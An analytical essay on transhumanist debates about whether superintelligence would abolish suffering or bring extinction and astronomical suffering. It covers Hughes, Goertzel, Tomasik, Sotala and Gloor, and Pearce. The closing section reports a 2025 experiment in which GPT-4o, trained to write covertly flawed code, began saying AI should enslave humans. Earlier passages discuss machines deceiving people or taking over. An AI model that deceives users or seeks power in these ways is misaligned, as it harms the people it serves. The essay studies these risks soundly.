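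How much this argument should worry the Institute depends on how many people would die during a delay and how much the delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Roughly 55 million people died in 2010, out of almost 7 billion. If AGI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would let about 0.8% of the people alive die. If we count only deaths among people already living, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Counting the suffering during that year would raise the threshold, and counting future generations would lower it a great deal.

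Goertzel doubted that delay would make anyone safer. He thought researchers would learn about the ethics of machines mainly by building early ones, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. He worried more that nasty people would misuse these early machines than that the machines would take over. He also thought that unaided humans might not survive the other technologies they were inventing, so waiting was dangerous too. The Institute replied that one of the early machines might undergo a hard takeoff before anyone had learned enough. The case for delay therefore depends largely on how quickly a machine could improve itself.

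In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, began by listing several beliefs he and Goertzel seemed to share, including that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it. He also thought they agreed that humanity was on a risky course.

### James Hughes and rule by machine

Hughes objected most strongly to the Institute's remedy. In his 2010 article he compared it to the Enlightenment hope that a wise monarch would impose reason on people who could not be trusted to govern themselves. He thought Yudkowsky's plan for a machine that follows the wishes humanity would have if it were better informed resembled the Marxist-Leninist idea that the Party understands the workers' true interests better than the workers do. He was also troubled that Yudkowsky considered it far easier to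 raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about global political change.

Michael Anissimov had answered part of this objection in a 2007 paper for the Institute, which Hughes quoted. Anissimov argued that power corrupts humans because evolution favoured leaders who rewarded their allies and punished their enemies. He argued that engineers could build a machine without selfish motives, which power would not corrupt. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that the machine would become a tyrant, but Hughes also believed that people should govern themselves, which they could not do if a machine made all the important decisions, even a perfectly honest one.

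Hughes's objection holds only if the change is slow enough for politics to keep up. It does not show that the danger is small. If a machine could take over the world in a few days, voters could not control it afterwards, and somebody would have to get its goals right in advance. In 2013 Hughes wrote that an accumulation of social effects was far more likely than a hard takeoff, and that democracies could manage it. He thought people overestimated the chance of a hard takeoff because of "the millennialist belief system around the Singularity", meaning something like the religious expectation that history is about to end in paradise or ruin.

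In 2007 he had called the Institute's outlook a form of "messianism" and compared its researchers to an order of warrior-monks. He reported their reply that medieval prophets were never in danger of fire falling from the sky, whereas we really do have nuclear weapons. He accepted that this was an important difference but thought the psychological similarities remained. Perhaps they do, but a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes argued that this kind of thinking leads people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as to overestimate them.

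Hughes did take the risks seriously. In 2013 he reported that every group among IEET's readers wanted the institute to give global catastrophic risks a higher priority. He was one of the "technoprogressives", who want governments to make new technologies safe and share their benefits fairly. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, or switches that could shut down parts of the internet, which repressive governments might also use.

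His politics may have limited his influence among transhumanists. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006) reports that fewer than 40% of the Association's members placed themselves anywhere on the left. The fear of an all-powerful government could appeal more widely, since another 22% were libertarians of some kind.

### Hughes on empathy and suffering

Hughes gave politics a large role in ending suffering. He wrote in 2007 that secular transhumanists generally expect to overcome most suffering through technology "and the advance of liberal democracy". Pearce expected much less from political reform.

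Hughes expected greater intelligence to help people reason about morality and foresee more of the consequences of their actions, but not to make them kind by itself. He pointed out that the ability to understand feelings does not correlate with IQ, and thought that people who wanted more compassion would need separate drugs, gene therapies or devices. This undermines the expectation that a superintelligent machine would end suffering. It also means that our descendants' choices would depend partly on whether they had decided to become more compassionate, as well as on their intelligence.

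His Buddhist-influenced objection concerns the machine's own welfare. IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015) gives his view that it would be unethical to create self-aware machine minds "geared only toward the satisfaction of human needs". The programme discussed his earlier essay, "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots". According to Buddhistdoor, the essay's ideal is a superintelligence that shares "intersubjective empathy" with humans about their common predicament.

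If a machine can suffer, this is a strong objection to building one as a servant. It is weaker against the Institute's proposal, because Yudkowsky had described his friendly superintelligence as a powerful optimisation process, which might have no experiences. Hughes was also telling people how they should build machines, which would be unnecessary if every superintelligence became compassionate by itself.

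Hughes's conclusion is similar to Pearce's wish for "sentience-friendly" AI, but there is no good evidence that he got it from Pearce, and Buddhists were concerned with suffering long before there were transhumanists. Hughes did know about abolitionism. In 2007 he compared the person abolitionists hope to create to a bodhisattva, someone who is at peace with the world and still works to help others, but he was describing the abolitionists' view and did not use it against the Institute. In a 2011 interview in Manniska Plus Magazine, Pearce treated Yudkowsky's programme and IEET's as separate strands of transhumanism, and called IEET's "a different road-map altogether".

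### Jønathan Lyons and the waking universe

*Abolition is Imperative in Kurzweil's Sixth Epoch Scenario* (Lyons, 2013) shows Pearce's influence most clearly. Lyons, a writer affiliated with IEET, said his abolitionism came from Pearce, and as a fellow vegan he admired Pearce for living by it. Lyons applied abolitionism to the last of Ray Kurzweil's six epochs of history, in which intelligence spreads through space and uses the resources it finds to "wake up" the universe.

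Lyons worried about anyone in the way of this future civilisation, which he called "What We Become". He thought it might be as heartless as the Borg in *Star Trek*, who consume whatever they find useful. It would probably begin with a bloodbath that killed almost every living creature on Earth. To prevent this, he wanted transhumanists to make abolitionism central to their philosophy before they had that kind of power. Their successors could then let each individual decide whether to join.

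Lyons does not mention the Institute, but his argument is very close to the Institute's. In both arguments, a powerful civilisation or machine would use up what people need to live unless somebody had given it the right values beforehand. He clearly did not hold the machine claim, because if intelligence brought compassion, nobody would have to install it. He did not rely on the choice claim either, since he was urging transhumanists to choose well, not predicting that they would.

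Lyons's safeguard may be too weak, because a civilisation committed only to ending suffering could kill everyone painlessly, like Muehlhauser and Helm's machine. To protect people who want to stay as they are, it would also need a separate principle of respecting their wishes. Lyons assumed that a commitment to ending suffering would lead to that respect.

Lyons wrote that the transhumanist community embraced the basic principle of eliminating unwanted suffering, but some of the transhumanists who replied to him did not. Stefano, who called his outlook Nietzschean, wanted to bring back *Tyrannosaurus rex* and disliked the idea of turning lions into cows. Giulio supported reducing suffering but doubted that anyone could abolish it, because people who get what they want soon suffer from lacking something else. Pearce answered that people could one day be born with the temperament of his colleague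 Anders Sandberg, who describes his own hedonic set-point as ridiculously high. Another commenter, Rick, was sceptical of abolitionism and arrived at much the same worry as the Institute. He thought that whatever succeeded us would be so different that it was unlikely to share our ethics or our longing for a world without pain.

There is little evidence that Kurzweil's admirers argued that the warnings were delaying a cure for suffering, though they would be the most likely people to do so. Hughes described singularitarians who thought that a sudden superintelligence would solve all of humanity's problems, so every other project was pointless. He suspected that they were a minority, and in his account they wanted the singularity to be "quick and positive", so they had reason to care about safety too. He also complained about libertarians who ignored inequality and global warming because they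 too expected superintelligence to solve everything, and he named Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's main donors, as one of them. At least some people with this expectation were therefore supporting the organisation that issued the warnings.

### Whether abolitionism caused the resistance

Among these writers, only Lyons drew openly on Pearce, and abolitionism led him towards the Institute's concern about goals. Goertzel and Hughes hoped that technology would relieve a great deal of suffering, but they gave other reasons for rejecting the warnings, especially their doubts about a hard takeoff. Hall expected intelligence to make machines moral, but he based this on human history rather than the nature of pain. Any claim that Pearce influenced these three would be a guess based on similar views.

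People could evidently take abolitionism seriously and still fear AI. Pearce and Jonatas Müller connected abolitionism and superintelligence on LessWrong, but neither concluded that superintelligent machines would be safe. Yudkowsky, once a Pearcean, became the best-known source of the warnings, and Pearce's co-founder Bostrom contributed the orthogonality thesis.

General optimism about technology is at least as good an explanation. Someone who thinks that inventions usually turn out well is likely to believe that science will eliminate pain and also to dislike being told to slow down, even if neither attitude causes the other. In the 2005 survey, 94% of members preferred openness to new technology over trying to ban it. This explanation is also an inference, because nobody asked the same members what they thought of the Institute. It can't be complete either, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues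 were optimistic about most technologies but made an exception for AI.

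## Suffering-focused researchers who feared superintelligence

The Singularity Institute warned that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals and of possible machine minds, worried more about the new beings such a machine might create. Like Pearce, he cares about every creature that can suffer and thinks nature contains a vast amount of misery. But in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a 70% or so chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented.

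He wrote the first version in December 2011 and revised it until 2019, so parts of it are probably later than the debates on LessWrong. The 70% is a personal judgement and covers only suffering. He accepts that settlers might also create a great deal of happiness, and that some people would think this made up for the suffering.

### How settling space could multiply suffering

In Tomasik's main scenarios, settlers could cause suffering without being cruel. They might make Mars habitable or send capsules of simple life to distant planets. If animals eventually lived there, most would die painfully soon after birth, as they do on Earth.

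Computers could add far more suffering. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what aliens are like, in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain. It might also simulate a war repeatedly to prepare for a real one. And it might do its ordinary work with huge numbers of small programs that learn from reward and punishment. Tomasik thinks we might conclude that these programs suffer if they resemble the pain circuits in our brains closely enough. He calls them suffering subroutines and fears that the superintelligence would keep using them because they were useful.

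His most general argument is about energy. Only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and living things capture only a little of that. Suppose a civilisation collected a billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives and spent it on computation. Even if each unit of energy produced a million times less suffering than it does in nature today, the total would be a thousand times greater. The argument is strong but depends entirely on whether computations can suffer.

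Pearce had suggested "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would make up for the harm done by space settlement. Nobody has found alien animals, and if they exist they may not suffer as ours do. Environmentalists would probably want to leave them alone. Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and our descendants were determined to help them, he would still expect settlement to increase suffering, because of the extra computation it would bring.

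Tomasik applies the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser. It might reduce suffering by destroying wild animals wherever it went, but a machine intelligent enough to do that would also carry out scientific research, perhaps including experiments on creatures that can feel, and would need a large workforce of intelligent robots. He thinks some paperclip maximisers would cause much more suffering than a friendly AI, and others less.

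He also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists and, like Bostrom, thinks a machine could know it without caring about it, just as many brilliant people eat meat despite knowing how much farm animals suffer.

Someone who shared all these fears might still favour settling space if crueller aliens would otherwise take it over. Tomasik tests this idea with invented numbers, in which alien settlement causes 1 unit of suffering and human settlement causes 0.5 if humane values prevail. If there is a 50% chance that humane values lose control, and the result is then as bad as alien settlement, the expected harm from human settlement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If humans stay at home, the expected harm equals the probability that aliens come. Human settlement is therefore better only if that probability is above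 75%, and Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that sure. But if the chance of losing control were 20%, the threshold would fall to 60%.

Tomasik would rather offer support for space settlement in return for safeguards than try to prevent it. These safeguards could include limits on spreading wildlife and on simulations that suffer. He expects somebody to settle space whatever he does, and thinks fighting it would only make people who care about suffering unpopular. He resisted this approach at first, but Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Institute's 2010 paper, won him over.

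### Superintelligence as a cause and as a cure

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, made such worries a research topic. They defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Both worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

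A future could be an s-risk even if almost everyone in it were happy. By one of Bostrom's estimates, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in agony, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, over a million times the number of people alive today.

Sotala and Gloor think competition might force people into lives that nobody would choose, and that a superintelligence could prevent this if it became powerful enough to have no rivals. For instance, if people could copy their minds onto computers, and anxious copies worked harder than happy ones, employers who used happy copies might go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expects these copies to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness and productivity going together.

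New technology would also give cruel people more power. A sadist could keep a victim alive indefinitely, and a game company could create thousands of conscious opponents for players to kill. Sotala and Gloor discuss the reply that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy", so cruelty will disappear once kindness is easier. This is close to Pearce's argument about eggs, and it works well for meat grown from cells. But if conscious opponents were the cheapest way to make a good game, players might be too lazy to ask whether their opponents could feel anything.

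A superintelligence could itself cause astronomical suffering in three main ways:

| Route | What the machine does | Why it might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | It builds robots or programs that feel pain | Pain is an efficient way to control their behaviour, and the machine cares only about humans or about something unrelated, such as paperclips |
| Mind crime | It runs simulations of people or animals that are detailed enough to suffer | It wants to study them, or to blackmail a rival that cares about them |
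| Flawed realisation | It builds something close to a utopia, with a terrible defect | Its makers gave it nearly the right values |

A kind goal may not prevent the first of these. Suppose a machine aims to create as much happiness as possible and calculates that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If robots that suffer are ready now and painless ones would take another year to design, it may send the robots that suffer.

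Flawed realisation is perhaps the most worrying outcome for anyone trying to make AI safe. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. A machine that learned their values accurately would have treated the pain as worth bearing. Sotala and Gloor argue that a small mistake in specifying a utopia could lead to more suffering than a goal unrelated to human values would, because a machine with a nearly correct goal will create many minds and have goals for what happens to them. In the extreme case, an error could reverse the machine's goal, so that it tried to bring about whatever humans most wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky has suggested never giving a machine a complete description of human values, so that it would not create a hell if its goal were reversed.

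What a superintelligence does about suffering therefore depends heavily on its goals, but also on whether rivals might threaten it. It also matters how simple a system can be and still suffer. If a short learning program is enough, a superintelligence could accidentally create trillions of programs that suffer. This is less likely if suffering requires something more complex, such as a particular model of oneself. Sotala and Gloor suggest that Pearce's gradients of bliss might be a way to build artificial minds that work well and never suffer.

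These researchers recommend ordinary work on aligning AI with human values, since most people do not want astronomical suffering. They also want fail-safes, because avoiding a hell should be easier than building a utopia. For example, a machine could have a simple second goal that takes over if the first fails a safety check. But they warn against making that second goal the reduction of suffering, because rival machines could then control the machine by threatening to create suffering.

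Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as severe and as probable as human extinction. They make a good case that each route they describe to such an outcome is possible, but listing the routes doesn't establish how probable any of them is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that research on these risks began only recently and that further work may identify other likely sources.

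### A small chance of a very large harm

Someone can think that superintelligence would probably end suffering and still have good reason to fear it. Suppose one unit is all the suffering that will ever happen on Earth if nobody builds a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence has a 90% chance of preventing all of it, a 1% chance of creating 1,000 new units, and a 9% chance of changing nothing. On average, it prevents 0.9 units and creates 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. The expected result is a net increase of 9.1 units, even though a good outcome is 90 times as likely as a terrible one.

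The next table keeps the 90% chance of success and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance of the harm | Size of the harm | Expected suffering created | Expected suffering prevented | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 | +9.1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.9 | +99.1 |

All of these inputs are guesses. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the 90% or the 1%. The size of the harm depends on how many minds a machine would create, whether they could suffer and how badly. The basic unit is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much insects suffer or how long life on Earth will last.

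The calculation also leaves out the astronomical suffering that a good superintelligence might prevent. Suppose that without a superintelligence there is a 2% chance that people will cause 1,000 units of new suffering through competition or cruelty, and that a superintelligence would stop this whenever it turned out well. That prevents another 0.9 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 18 units on average. In the example with a 1% chance of 1,000 units, the expected change in suffering goes from +9.1 to −8.9, so building the machine now looks like the better choice, although there is hardly any evidence for the 2% guess.

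Pearce's theory of consciousness holds that digital computers cannot feel anything. If he is right, subroutines and simulated animals running on them cannot suffer, and most of the harm these researchers feared would not occur. Vinding questioned him about the theory in 2021, partly for the benefit of people trying to reduce future suffering, many of whom assume that digital minds are possible.

But it is not enough to think Pearce is probably right. Suppose someone is 99% sure that computers can't suffer, and puts the chance of the harm at 1% if they can. The overall chance is then 0.01%, as in the last two rows of the table. At that chance, the benefits outweigh a harm of 1,000 units but not a harm of a million. For the larger harm, the person would have to be about 99.99% sure of Pearce's theory for the two sides to balance. Very few people should be that sure of any theory of consciousness.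 But someone who lets such tiny probabilities decide the matter can always reverse the result by imagining a larger harm or benefit.

Pearce accepts that he could be wrong. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he wrote that people who don't believe in digital suffering need to make sure they are not making "a morally catastrophic error". He has proposed a physics experiment to look for the quantum effects his theory requires in the brain, but nobody has carried it out.

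### Pearce and other abolitionists in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 interview on HedWeb, Pearce admitted that AI's progress had surprised him, but he still expected suffering to last for at least several more centuries. Most parents still conceive children without choosing their genes, and he thought the reproductive revolution had stalled after the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by editing the genes of babies in China. Meat grown from cells was also reaching shops very slowly.

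The interview ended with Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will very probably wipe out life on Earth soon. Pearce said this would bring the last unpleasant experience much closer, as a traditional negative utilitarian might wish, but added, "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong." Tomasik's argument gives reason to doubt that wiping out life would end suffering, since the machines that replaced us might suffer or create others that did.

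Pearce was more hopeful about timing in his posts the following year, asking whether "abolitionist AI" could help to end suffering this century (Pearce, 2026). He thought that editing a dozen or so genes might make unpleasant experience trivial, and that AI could help to find the right combinations. He acknowledged large biological difficulties but considered politics the greater obstacle. When Elon Musk announced that humanity had entered the singularity, Pearce replied that there was just as much suffering as before and that people had the same hedonic set-points. He had made the same caveat in 2007, before the AI boom.

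David Pearce expects AI to do much of the work of abolishing suffering. In a London talk in 2025, he argued that only digital AI could carry out cosmic rescue missions, because biological humans almost certainly could not make the journey. On Earth, he imagines AI monitoring every cubic metre of land and sea through drones and sensors, controlling the fertility of wild animals and treating their diseases. If he is right about consciousness, these machines would not suffer while they worked, which answers part of Tomasik's objection, though somebody would still have to choose their goals.

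In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, Pearce (2026) told a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area that "Abolitionist ASI is a potential x-risk." He meant that an artificial superintelligence told to end suffering might end life. His main safeguard, which he calls "High-Tech Jainism", is to write the sanctity of all sentient life into law and the machine's code. He also expects people to love life more once nobody suffers.

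As in his 2011 talk, Pearce relies on the machine's programmers to make it kind, and the rule he suggests needs careful wording. If the rule forbids the machine to end any sentient life, the machine may have to keep an animal alive in agony it cannot treat. If the rule allows exceptions for severe suffering, someone has to ensure that the machine does not apply them to most wild animals.

Pearce has been ambivalent about research on s-risks. When someone asked him in 2025 whether groups such as the Center on Long-Term Risk should shut down, he said no, but urged them to think before publishing, because discussing how someone might deliberately cause suffering could do harm. He thought the abolitionist project would remove the worst of these risks, and conceded that this reasoning was "awfully convenient". But editing the genes of every animal on Earth would not stop anyone from building a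 new mind that could suffer, unless his theory of consciousness rules such minds out.

A new version of *The Abolitionist Project*, published under Pearce's name in 2026, expresses deep uncertainty about whether current AI systems are conscious and urges developers to avoid designs that might produce suffering. This conflicts with his other writing that year, in which he compared the moral status of digital superintelligences to that of a rock. Pearce also wants AI to produce abolitionist books in enormous numbers, so AI may have written some of the text, but the precaution is sensible either way.

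Other abolitionists have concentrated on genes. Systemic Actions for the Alleviation of Suffering (2024), in *Suffering Abolitionism*, surveyed the main organisations. The Far Out Initiative, a company where Pearce is director of bioethics, wants to breed farm animals with genetic resistance to suffering. Its model is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose unusual genes leave her almost free of pain and anxiety. Invincible Wellbeing, where Pearce holds the same title, is trying to estimate how much distress different groups of animals can feel. The company's founder, Michael Sparks, asked GPT-4 to write the platform of a "Suffering Abolitionist Party" and loved the result, but this was AI as a research assistant or speechwriter, not a superintelligence ending suffering on its own initiative.

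Academic work on abolitionism has a similar emphasis. In *Abolitionism in transhumanism*, Mackett (2025) concludes that genetic and biomedical enhancement could lead to a future without suffering. He starts from the idea that humans have an inherent drive to avoid suffering and to flourish. That drive gives people a reason to use the technology on themselves, but his argument, like Pearce's manifesto, does not explain why they would use it on other animals, such as fish.

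Mackett (2026), in *Full moral status and trans-sufferers*, asks whether people who could no longer suffer would still have full moral status. Many theories connect moral status with the capacity to suffer, and he thinks this emphasis marginalises such people. This would be a serious problem if a machine applied one of these theories literally, because it might protect everyone until the abolitionist project succeeded and then treat them as if they no longer mattered.

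### Recent arguments for convergence

William Joy, who interviewed Pearce in 2025, defended a view much closer than Pearce's to the expectation that superintelligence would end suffering. Joy argued that if moral claims depend on facts about minds, a more intelligent machine should be better at judging them. It might then revise its own values repeatedly until it saw that it ought to eradicate suffering throughout the universe. Pearce also thinks value is objective, but he repeated his view that a machine without feelings cannot recognise it.

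The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues more cautiously that a paperclip maximiser would presumably have to understand human moral philosophy better than any human does in order to deceive people. He accepts that it might never use this knowledge to question its own goal, but he does not think this is obvious. He adds that if knowledge has no tendency to make minds better, it is hard to see why education would make people better.

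Other defenders of convergence base their argument on how engineers now build AI. Bostrom had imagined a machine with a fixed desire strong enough to override whatever it learned. Today's developers train a system on examples and rewards, and cannot simply write a goal into it. These defenders argue that a system that learned mathematics and philosophy this way might also learn that some goals are not worth pursuing. If it had no feelings, it might try to acquire them, just as humans might try a new experience if every alien they met called it the best thing in life.

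This weakens the picture of a machine whose makers give it one precise goal. But if training does not reliably produce the intended goal, it may produce a bad one as easily as a good one. Reasoning may also only make a mind's views more consistent. Two minds that start with different values could then each remove every contradiction and still disagree, so a machine's starting values would matter more than its intelligence. Defenders of convergence need to explain how reasoning alone would lead a mind that values paperclips to value pleasure instead.

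Even if the optimists are right that a superintelligence would discover what is morally best, it might not put ending suffering first. One of them, who thinks the orthogonality thesis is about as likely to be false as true, accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone if that were objectively best. A superintelligence that converged on classical utilitarianism might also do what Sotala and Gloor describe and send out robots that suffer, because waiting would mean losing too many happy lives. The same optimist still sees about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity, so this optimism is no reason to stop working on safety.

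Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 do not show that more capable models acquire benevolent goals regardless of their training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, already a capable model, to write code with security flaws that it did not mention to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Other models behave kindly most of the time, but their developers train them to, on text written by humans who mostly disapprove of cruelty. A better test would be to train increasingly capable models towards harmful goals and see whether the more capable ones came to reject them. Even that could not settle what a superintelligence would do, because defenders of convergence could say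 that the models were not yet intelligent enough, and Pearce could say that none of them had ever felt pain.
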